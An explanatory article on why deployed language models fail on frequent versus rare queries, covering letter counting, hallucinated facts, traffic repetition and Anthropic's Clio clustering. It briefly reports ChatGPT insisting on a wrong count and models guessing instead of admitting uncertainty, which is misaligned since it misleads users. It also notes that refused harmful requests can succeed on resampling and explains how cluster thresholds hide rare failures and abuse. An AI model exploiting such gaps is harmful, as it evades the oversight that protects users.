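# Frequent and Rare Failing Queries in Deployed Language Models

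## What makes a failing query frequent or rare?

A deployed language model is a text-generating program that the public can use, either through a chat service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or inside another product such as a search engine. A query is what a user sends to the model, together with any preceding conversation. A failing query gets a wrong, harmful or useless answer at least some of the time. Some failing queries come from a great many people and others from almost nobody, and this difference strongly affects which failures developers notice and repair.

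A well-known frequent failing query is the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" (three). According to Yank-Jacobs's *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026), it became the internet's standard example of an odd AI failure in 2024, when most models miscounted letters about half the time. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could answer it "at long last", as 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported.

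One obscure failing query asks for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Presumably very few people have ever asked this question, and it is hard to imagine a company announcing a fix.

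### Some terms from machine learning

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A separate program first cuts the text into these tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which an algorithm selects by how often each chunk occurs in text. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives as "str", "raw" and "berry".

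The model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same query can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the answer repeatable.

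Developers can change a model's behaviour with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on chosen examples, which changes its internal parameters.

Developers can use embeddings to sort queries by what they ask for. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a token or a longer text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Clustering algorithms then group queries with similar embeddings. Each group is one practical approximation of a query type, which is a set of differently worded queries that ask for the same thing.

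### The overall failure rate

Suppose someone has sorted all the queries that a model receives into types and numbered them. The traffic share pᵢ is the fraction of all queries that belong to type i, and fᵢ is the chance that a query of that type gets a failing answer. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ pᵢ fᵢ = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

Kalai and colleagues write a model's error rate in nearly this form. For every prompt and every erroneous response to it, they multiply the probability of the prompt by the probability that the model gives that response, then add up the products. Grouping the prompts into types turns their sum into F, where fᵢ is the average failure chance within a type, weighted by how often users send each prompt.

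Suppose one query type makes up 1 in 1,000 queries, another makes up 1 in 10 million, and both always fail. The first adds 0.1% to F and the second adds 0.00001%. On a service that handles a billion queries a day, the first produces a million failures daily and the second produces a hundred. It would take 10,000 types of the smaller size to add as much to F as the larger one.

The few query types with large shares of the traffic form its head, and the many with tiny shares form its tail. These terms predate today's chatbots. In *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2021) at Amazon's Alexa division used them for high-usage and low-usage requests to a commercial voice assistant. Rarity in their data was relative, since nine of the 20 tail types they chose to monitor had samples of more than 10,000 queries.

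The boundary of the head also depends on how narrowly the types are defined. Splitting "count the letters in a word" into one type per word doesn't change F, because fᵢ is an average, but it replaces one fairly large entry with thousands of tiny ones.

### Rare queries and rare failures

A failure can be rare because few people send the query or because the model seldom fails on it. These two properties are separate and combine in four ways.

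| | Usually fails | Seldom fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Common query** | The r's in "strawberry", put to ChatGPT before the correction of April 2026 | Albert Einstein's birthday |
| **Rare query** | Adam Kalai's birthday | One particular wording of a request for instructions to make chlorine gas, which the model nearly always refuses |

Einstein is in the table because large models seldom err on facts that appear often in their training text, as Kalai and colleagues note. The chlorine example follows *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), in which Jones, Tong and colleagues sampled many answers to single queries of this sort. Many queries produced the unwanted behaviour with a probability above zero but below 1%, so a query that the model refuses on most attempts can still yield usable instructions on a later one. They call this the elicitation probability, and fᵢ is the same idea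 applied to failures of any kind and averaged over a type.

Queries in opposite cells of the table can contribute equally to F. A query with a share of 1 in 10 million that always fails contributes 0.00001%, and so does a query with a share of 1 in 1,000 that fails once in 10,000 answers. On a billion queries a day, each produces about a hundred failures. All hundred people who send the rare query get a bad answer, and asking again does not help them. Of the million who send the common query, about a hundred get a bad answer, and nearly all of those would get a good one on a second try. A tester who thinks of the rare query will see it fail on the first attempt, but may never think of it. The common query is easy to think of but takes roughly 10,000 samples to fail.

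A model can give varying answers to a query and still fail it every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" each time. The correct answer is one, so all ten answers were wrong. This suggests a failure rate close to 100%, though ten trials are too few to measure it precisely.

### Three meanings of "the same query"

When a developer says a query now works, it matters a good deal which queries count as the same query. Letter counting has been a public example of this since OpenAI's announcement.

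In the narrowest sense, two queries are the same if they have the same wording. In April 2026, ChatGPT could correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry". Users then replaced "strawberry" with "cranberry", and 9to5Google reported that ChatGPT repeatedly found one r. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test* (2026) reports trying both words on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model in ChatGPT. The model correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but found only two in "cranberry", which also has three. Both outlets raised the suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer, that is, stored a reply for one known question. The results would also fit a model that had seen the famous question many times in training, and neither outlet had evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

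In a wider sense, two queries are the same if they belong to the same query type, here all questions of the form "how many times does this letter occur in this word?". *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) measured models on the whole type. It drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large text collection and generated questions from templates, so that a one-line program could supply every correct answer. Across seven models, most of them from 2024, the average accuracy on counting a given letter was 77%, and GPT-4o reached 89%. Every model ran at temperature 0, so the remaining 11% is best understood as the share of letter-and-word combinations that GPT-4o gets wrong, rather than the chance that it gets a particular combination wrong on a given run. In everyday use, fᵢ reflects both, because some wordings within a type fail more than others and each wording may fail on only some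 samples.

In the widest sense, two failing queries are the same if they share a failure cause, the weakness in the system that makes them fail. For letter counting, the usual explanation is that models receive tokens rather than letters. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, in *The Strawberry Problem*, call tokenization a fundamental limitation behind such failures, and found in controlled tasks that character skills appear suddenly and only late in training. If that explanation is right, the same cause produces failures across different products and phrasings. In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, found two p's in "Google" and spelled "journalism" as "journadism" (Shrivastava, *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words*). Google responded that counting within words is a known challenge for language models. In September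 2026, a video spread of ChatGPT miscounting the e's in a word and then insisting on the wrong number (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*).

The token explanation is probably incomplete. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) forced words into single-character tokens, and the models still failed to count reliably. Uzan and Pinter object to experiments that force this split by inserting special characters, because the resulting input is unlike the models' training text. But their own statistics also suggest that tokens are not the full explanation. Correct counting had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05 on average), but it had a clear negative correlation with the true number of occurrences (−0.31) and with the length of the word (−0.21).

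Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied small open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and found information about the letter count in the early and middle layers. Components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the correct number. Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out the count, so the result is limited evidence about current chat services. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and got the count right in a test by Kalai and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues conclude that tokens are an obstacle that a better model can overcome.

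*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) compared errors over a large number of words and found that how common a word is had no significant effect on the errors. Repeated letters did have an effect, and most of the models could not count correctly when a letter occurred more than twice, as "r" does in both "strawberry" and "cranberry". So a word that perhaps one user a year asks about seems about as likely to cause a failure as a word that everyone asks about, and for the same reason.

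A query can therefore be rare while its cause is common. Suppose that 10,000 letter-counting questions each make up 1 in 10 million queries and always fail. Each question seems negligible when examined alone. If they share a cause, however, that cause produces failures in 0.1% of all traffic, the same share as the large type in the arithmetic above. The effect of a correction then depends on whether it changes the answer to one wording, to a type, or to every query the cause affects.

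Other failures in the tail involve what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, such as Kalai's birthday, which a model cannot work out from any pattern in the data. Teaching a model that date does not help it with anyone else's birthday. But part of this failure is common to a huge number of queries. The model gave a date when it could have said that it did not know, and Kalai and colleagues trace this habit to training and evaluation that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

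### Frequency and harm

F counts all failures equally, though some do more harm than others. A better measure of a correction's value is pᵢ × fᵢ × hᵢ, which is traffic share times failure chance times the average harm from one failure of that type. The type with a share of 1 in 10 million deserves as much effort as the one with a share of 1 in 1,000 if each of its failures does 10,000 times the harm. That ratio is large, but not absurd if the rare failure is a wrong drug dose and the common one is a miscounted letter.

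Wang and colleagues singled out traffic that was "tail yet critical". Their examples of low-usage requests include buying a book, where a mistake can cost the customer money. A system based only on average performance would give such requests very little weight.

The product is less useful when the potential harm is extreme. Jones and colleagues point out that for high-stakes risks a single failure can be catastrophic, so the developer needs to know whether it will happen at all, which can't be learned from an average over traffic. Harm is also the hardest of the three factors to quantify. Developers can estimate pᵢ and fᵢ from logs and repeated sampling, but estimating hᵢ requires judging who will receive the answer and what they will do with it. The estimate also depends on whose harm counts. Hardly anyone needs ChatGPT to find the r's in "strawberry", but the question had embarrassed OpenAI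 in public for well over a year, which may be a large part of why OpenAI corrected the error and announced the fix.

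## How much traffic is rare, and do models fail more often on it?

Web search has the longest public record of how often people repeat a query. Google states that 15% of the searches it sees each day are ones it has never seen before. This share was 25% in 2007 and has been 15% since 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2022). Google handles billions of searches a day, so hundreds of millions of them are new.

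Google presumably treats two queries as the same only if their wording is identical. An old question with a new typo would then count as new, which inflates the figure. But a search that only two people have made in ten years would not count as new, even though it is rare, so the share of search traffic that is rare could be well above 15%.

### Repetition in public chat logs

Much of what outside researchers know about repetition in chat comes from two public datasets. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers gave free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and collected a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, is several times larger. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models. Neither dataset is a random sample of chat traffic. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both, reports a cluster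 of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Researchers often remove duplicates before using WildChat, and the number they remove depends heavily on what they count as a duplicate. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with 3,199,860 conversations from WildChat-4.8M and dropped 10% as exact copies. This test is strict because the whole conversation has to match. If the match includes the model's answers, two people who send the same question but get differently worded replies do not count as a repeat.

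A looser test removed 47% of about 990,000 WildChat conversations as near-duplicates, based on the short sequences of text they shared (*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, 2025). The user-simulator project took the English conversations that were new in the larger release and filtered out those with frequently recurring seven-word sequences. This removed 76% of them, leaving 247,830 of 1,016,665.

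Most of this repetition probably comes from reused templates and a small number of users, rather than from many people having the same question. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) traced near-duplicates in WildChat to prompt templates with slightly different inputs, and one template accounted for as many as 81,196 conversations. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) notes that a small number of users contribute a large number of similar prompts. The later part of WildChat-4.8M has huge spikes in daily conversations, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes to automated-looking use, such as identical templates for translation. A query type can therefore make up a large share of traffic but matter to only one user with a script.

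### Repetition by meaning

Semantic caches give an estimate of how often queries repeat, even when the wording differs. A semantic cache stores past queries with their answers. When a new query arrives, the system computes its embedding and looks for the stored query with the closest one. If the two are similar enough, the system reuses the stored answer instead of generating a new one. Similarity usually means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The hit rate is the fraction of queries with a close enough match, so it roughly measures how much traffic belongs to a query type the system has already seen.

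*TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) stored half of each public dataset and looked up the other half. *InstCache* (2024) ran GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on the English part of WildChat.

| Queries | Required similarity | Share with a match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, English | 0.95 | 18% | *InstCache* |
| WildChat, English | 0.90 | 22% | *InstCache* |
| WildChat | 0.80 | 40% | Cheema and colleagues |
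| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.80 | 68% | Cheema and colleagues |

The hit rate rises as the required similarity falls, though the two projects used different embedding models, so their thresholds are not on quite the same scale. The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026) compared caches on nine datasets and chose its threshold so that every dataset had a hit rate of at least 10%.

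A cache can also wrongly match questions that need different answers, such as "Why is X good?" and "Why is X bad?", because their embeddings are similar. Cheema and colleagues measured this on pairs of Quora questions that human annotators had labelled as duplicates or not. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 90% of the cache's matches were real duplicates. At 0.97, the proportion rose to 97%, but the cache found only about a fifth of the duplicates. The paired questions were unusually alike to begin with, and free-form chat would probably be harder. Some higher hit rates in the literature deserve even less weight as measures of traffic. For example, *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports up to 68.8%, but on a test set that its developers made themselves.

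Half of a public dataset holds a few hundred thousand queries. A service that stores billions would find a near match more often, so 40% could be too low for a large service. It could also be too high because of the false matches and the templates. It is also unclear how many different people wrote the matching queries. *MeanCache* (2024) examined ChatGPT conversations and found that about 31% of queries closely resembled an earlier query by the same user. A person who rephrases a question after a bad answer would produce this pattern.

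Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, groups usage into much broader categories, by work task. In its January 2026 report, it found over 3,000 distinct tasks in Claude.ai, its chat service, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. That share had fallen to 19% by March 2026, partly because coding was moving to other products (Anthropic, 2026).

Even these very broad groups have a long tail. If ten tasks account for 24% of conversations and about 3,000 others share the remaining 76%, each of the others averages roughly 1 conversation in 4,000. One coding task can include millions of different bugs, and a correction for one may not help with the rest.

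### Long conversations and agent tasks

Search queries are usually a few words long and stand alone. A chat query includes the preceding conversation, which makes an exact repeat much less likely. "Make it shorter" is probably among the most common messages chatbots receive, but the text to be shortened is different nearly every time. WildChat averages at least 2.5 turns per conversation, so more than half of its queries follow earlier turns.

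Each turn is another chance for two conversations to diverge. Suppose 40% of opening messages have a near match, and every later turn independently matches with the same probability. The chance that all five turns of a conversation match is then 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Assuming independence makes this estimate too low, since people who start with the same problem often continue in similar ways. But the model's answers are also part of the history, and they vary from sample to sample, which can make conversations diverge even when the users write similar messages.

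This argument is based on how chat queries are built, because none of these studies measured repetition by conversation length. In the LMSYS experiment, Cheema and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation. *MeanCache* identifies context as a source of false matches, because a cache that compares only the latest message will treat two follow-up questions as the same even when they refer to different things.

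An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, for example to run code or search files. Its context fills up with file contents, error messages and intermediate results, which are rarely the same for two users. *SemanticALLI* (2026) tested caching for an agent system on 500 prompts from a test set, not live traffic. It found no exact repeats, although 39% of the prompts had a match at a similarity of 0.90.

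However, automated traffic is more repetitive than chat when queries are grouped by task. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 32% of its business customers' API traffic, compared with 24% on Claude.ai. (An API is the interface other software uses to query a model.) A company's program tends to send the same instructions thousands of times with different documents attached, so a mistake in the instructions causes frequent failures, while failures that depend on one strange document are rare.

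### Accuracy on rare facts

In WildChat, about 60% of queries had no near match at a threshold of 0.80. If those queries failed at the same rate as the others, they would account for about 60% of all failures. If they failed more often, their share would be higher.

Most of the evidence on whether models fail more often on rare queries comes from questions about facts that are rare in training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from two standard collections and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents containing both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model whose training text was public, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 matching documents and over 55% when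 there were 10,000.

The document count was imprecise. In a manual check of 300 questions, 33% of the sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Human annotators with access to the source text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents caused the accuracy. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web dataset, deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. On questions with few documents, both did badly, so deletion made little difference. This is fairly convincing evidence of a causal link for facts that many documents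 cover.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) measured the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views. Its PopQA dataset has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it answered 19% correctly, only slightly more than the 15% for an open model with 6 billion parameters, even though GPT-3 is far larger. The effect of popularity varied with the kind of question. Models were usually right about which country a place is in, whether or not the place was popular, probably because they could often guess from the name.

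In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), Sun and colleagues divided the entities in each field into head, torso and tail by popularity, and found that accuracy fell with popularity for GPT-4, Llama 2-70B and other models. On academic subjects, GPT-4 scored only 16% even for head entities. Towards the tail, GPT-4 gave fewer false answers because it declined to answer more often, while Llama 2-70B gave more false answers.

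Those models are several generations old. Li (2026), *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models, including ones from mid-2026, on questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity. GPT-5.5 scored 83% overall and 67% on the sixth tier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, scored 17% on that tier, or 46% when it wrote out intermediate reasoning. On the seventh tier, which includes questions about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, the best models scored 22–28% and the median was about 8%.

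The decline across tiers partly results from how Li assigned them, using six reference models of increasing capability. A question went into the sixth tier if Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer it and Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, could not. Other models' scores fall in the same order, which is more informative. Li also scored refusals the same as wrong answers, which puts cautious models at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.6, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

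Li's results qualify Mallen and colleagues' expectation that larger models would not get far into the tail at practical sizes. GPT-5.5 answered many questions that a trillion-parameter model missed. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy, but newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning, but apparently not at storing obscure facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent despite scaling.

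*Beyond Questions* (2026) found more mixed results. It split entities into three popularity levels, with 200 at each level, and measured precision (how much of what a model states is correct) and recall (how much of the known information it states). From the least to the most popular level, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures with popularity, and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed on either. Whether models fail more often on rare entities therefore depends on the model and on whether failures include omissions or only false statements.

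### Kalai and colleagues' bound

The theoretical case for more errors on rare facts comes from the work by Kalai and colleagues that supplied the birthday example. They consider arbitrary facts of that kind, and assume that each question has one correct answer. A question is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data with an actual answer, as opposed to "I don't know". The singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

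error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training data give to the answers that the model rates above a certain threshold.

Suppose that sr is 20% and δ is zero. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the model must get at least roughly 19% of questions wrong. With a million examples, that minimum drops to about 8%. With 10,000, the bound is below zero, so it doesn't establish a minimum error rate.

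The errors in the proof come from facts the model has never seen, not from facts it saw once and forgot. The proof uses the singleton rate because it estimates how often the next question will be one that was absent from training (the Good–Turing estimate). A model cannot work out an unseen birthday, but if its training text usually answers such questions, a model that imitates that text will usually answer too. Kalai and colleagues also prove a nearly matching upper limit on the error rate, which shows that a calibrated learner could remember everything it has seen and err at about the singleton rate. Real models do worse, since BLOOM-176B missed most questions whose facts appeared in around ten documents.

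The theorem assumes that the training data contain no false answers, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that correct answers are random and independent of one another. It applies to base models, which have learned to imitate text but have not yet been trained as assistants. That later training can make a model less calibrated, in which case δ is no longer small. The bound does not make errors inevitable in a deployed system because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

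An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) observes that without an extra regularity assumption, the 2023 guarantee disappears once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The general relationship still has some empirical support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination changed with the novelty of the training set as the 2023 theory predicts.

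### Rare in training and rare in traffic

The bound also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training data, so a question that is rare in training is rare in traffic by definition. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that one may expect even more errors when it fails. For rare queries in real traffic, it therefore matters how many are also rare in the training data.

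*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models, and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across the five types, but fell to 0.10 among the 200 least mentioned entities of each type.

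Some of that fall occurs because correlations shrink when a sample covers only a narrow range. The correlation among the 200 most mentioned entities was also lower, at 0.41. Still, within the tail, the amount of training text about something hardly predicts how many people look it up. Page views are only a stand-in for chat traffic, but they measure what people look up rather than what they write about.

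Recent events can draw many queries despite having little training text. Mozafari and colleagues counted page views only up to the end of 2024, when OLMo's training data ended, because interest in some subjects, such as Greenland, rose later. A model without access to newer text may get thousands of questions about last week's news, which its training data doesn't cover. A shop's support chatbot has the same problem on a smaller scale. Customers may ask about the returns policy all day, but the policy appears on a single web page that may not be in the model's training data.

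Other frequent queries fail even though the training text covers them well. For example, models can miscount the letters in "strawberry", a common word. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also reproduce common misconceptions from its training text. Repeating a misconception more often in that text makes the error more likely.

The opposite case is probably more common. Most queries that nobody has sent before are new combinations of familiar things, such as an email to a landlord about a broken boiler that has to mention the tenant's asthma and stay under 100 words. The model was trained on many letters of complaint and will usually write a decent one. Such a query is rare but nearly as easy as a common one, whereas a question about Adam Kalai's birthday is both rare and hard. Studies of rare facts provide good evidence about the second kind of query but little about the first,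 so we can't simply multiply their error rates by the 60% of WildChat queries that had no near match.

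## How are recurring failures found in live traffic?

A developer can't read a log of a million queries, and most of the answers are probably fine. To find recurring failures, the developer collects signs that an answer was bad, judges individual answers, groups similar failures, ranks the groups and gives the top ones to a person to review. The developer can miss a failure at any step, and is more likely to miss a rare one than a common one.

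### Signals from users

The most direct signal comes from a thumbs-down button, sometimes with a box where users can explain what was wrong. Both depend on the user noticing the failure and bothering to report it. People who ask how many r's are in "strawberry" generally know the answer and are testing the model, so they would notice a wrong answer, but someone who asks for Adam Kalai's birthday and is confidently given a date in July has no easy way to tell that it is wrong. Reports therefore tend to miss false answers that users take on trust. They also include good answers that users disliked, such as a justified refusal or an honest opinion of a business plan.

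Low reporting rates make rare failures much harder to see. If 1 in 100 users who get a bad answer reports it, a query type that fails a million times a day still produces 10,000 reports, but a type that fails a hundred times a day produces only one.

Developers can also look at how users react to an answer. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the question, interrupt the answer or give up. These signs require no extra effort from the user, so they are far more common than explicit feedback. Amazon has used rephrasing to correct its Alexa assistant automatically. But people also leave after a good answer, and rephrase when they realise they want something slightly different, so none of these signs reliably indicates a failure.

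Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by three outside research groups. A Stanford group found that friction between users and Claude was common but often productive, because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted. An Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Pushback can therefore mean that the model was wrong, or that it was right and the user didn't like the response. Neither result shows how reliably pushback indicates failure, and both rely on Claude's reading of the conversations.

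### Graders

A grader is a model instructed to judge whether an answer shows a specified failure. It can check answers that no user complained about, including answers that an unreleased model gives to old queries.

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested one such grader at Anthropic. Claude and human reviewers both rated the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were for safety. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged half of the conversations as potentially harmful. Ordinary traffic has far fewer clear cases, so agreement there could be lower. Constant bias also doesn't affect a rank correlation, so a grader that scored everything one point too high would still do well.

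Tamkin and colleagues then compared Claude's ratings with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers, separate models that detect harmful conversations. Across groups of similar conversations, the correlation was 0.71. Many of the disagreements followed a pattern. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. These count as classifier errors only if Claude's ratings were correct, and some of the ratings may have been wrong.

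The wording of the question introduces another bias. A grader asked to name the problem in each conversation will name one even when nothing went wrong, so Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends giving it an explicit "nothing notable" option. It also warns that Claude tends to describe minor issues in strong terms and may label a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Anthropic advises against using such descriptions to measure how often a harm occurs.

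Even a fairly good grader produces mostly false alarms when failures are uncommon. Suppose 1% of answers fail, and a grader catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good answers. In a million answers, it flags 9,000 real failures and 49,500 good answers, so about 15% of its flags are correct.

Grouping can help with this, because false alarms scattered over thousands of topics won't form large groups. But the Dungeons & Dragons errors shared a topic, so they would form a group, and someone would have to read a few examples to discover that they were false alarms.

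Software can check some answers more reliably, but it can't do this for most chat answers. For example, a one-line program can count the letters in a word, and a compiler can reject invalid code.

### Grouping by meaning

Software companies grouped and counted failures well before chatbots. Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting collected reports from computers on which a program had crashed. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum et al., 2009) describes the system's first ten years, during which it received billions of reports. The system sorted them into "buckets" using details such as the program's name and version and where in the code it failed. Developers used the size of each bucket to decide what to fix first. A wrong answer usually lacks the clear sign of failure and the code location that come with a crash, so developers of language models group failures by meaning.

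Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is a detailed public example of grouping by meaning. Anthropic built it to study how people use Claude and to find misuse, but the same steps can group failures:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user asked for. The answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other proper nouns.
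2. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these steps until the assignments settle.
4. Claude reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words.
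5. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Claude checks the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse as a tree or a map.

Anthropic does not publish k, because an abuser could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the first step.

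The question used in the first step determines what the clusters can show. If that question is only about what the user wanted, a cluster about counting letters will contain both right and wrong answers. A developer looking for failures has to add a question about the outcome, such as whether the user needed several attempts. Analysts can then colour the map by the answers to that question and look for clusters where many conversations went badly.

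### Clio's accuracy

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 20 broad categories and 15 languages. Clio clustered them without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to the category that fitted it best. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It was 84% on a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, and Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic examples.

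Human reviewers also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors were omissions in summaries of long conversations that covered several topics. Across 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

These are good results for sorting conversations by topic. But according to Anthropic's appendix, the 2024 validation did not cover questions about the model's behaviour, so the figures don't measure how reliably Clio would group wrong answers. The 94% figure is also not evidence about small groups, because the artificial categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each.

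Clustering is least stable for small groups. Differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic. If someone asks for a cover letter and then gets a wrong answer about a visa, the visa question may not appear in the results.

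### The minimum cluster size

Clio shows a cluster only if it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. The separate minimum for accounts is necessary because one person with a script could easily produce 50 conversations.

The minimum protects privacy by keeping a summary from describing just one person. Anthropic hides low-frequency topics because they may be specific to individuals. Removing names is not always enough, since a rare illness and an unusual job can together identify someone. Counts can also reveal information about one person. In Anthropic's example, 70% of users in a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, so a reader can work out that the one remaining user was highly frustrated.

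The minimum and the other safeguards seem to work well together. Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of raw conversations and 1.5% of summaries, but in none of the final cluster descriptions from a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The same rule hides rare failures. If nine people receive the same wrong drug dose, Clio will hide their cluster just as it would hide nine people discussing the same illness. Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters instead of dropping them, but the merged description covers unrelated activities. In 2026, privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any users from Clio's output, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic responded that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies, which would hide more rare failures.

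Anthropic drops the minimum for safety investigations, where a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. These investigations found a network of accounts generating search-engine keywords, although no single conversation broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues still list rare behaviours among Clio's fundamental limitations, because it finds only patterns that span many conversations.

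This limitation comes partly from the clustering. K-means puts every conversation into a cluster, so an isolated failure ends up in the nearest large one. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 conversations includes five failures of the same kind. Claude reads 50 random summaries before naming the cluster, so it has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five. Even if it does, the name will probably describe the other 995.

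### Tests with known failure patterns

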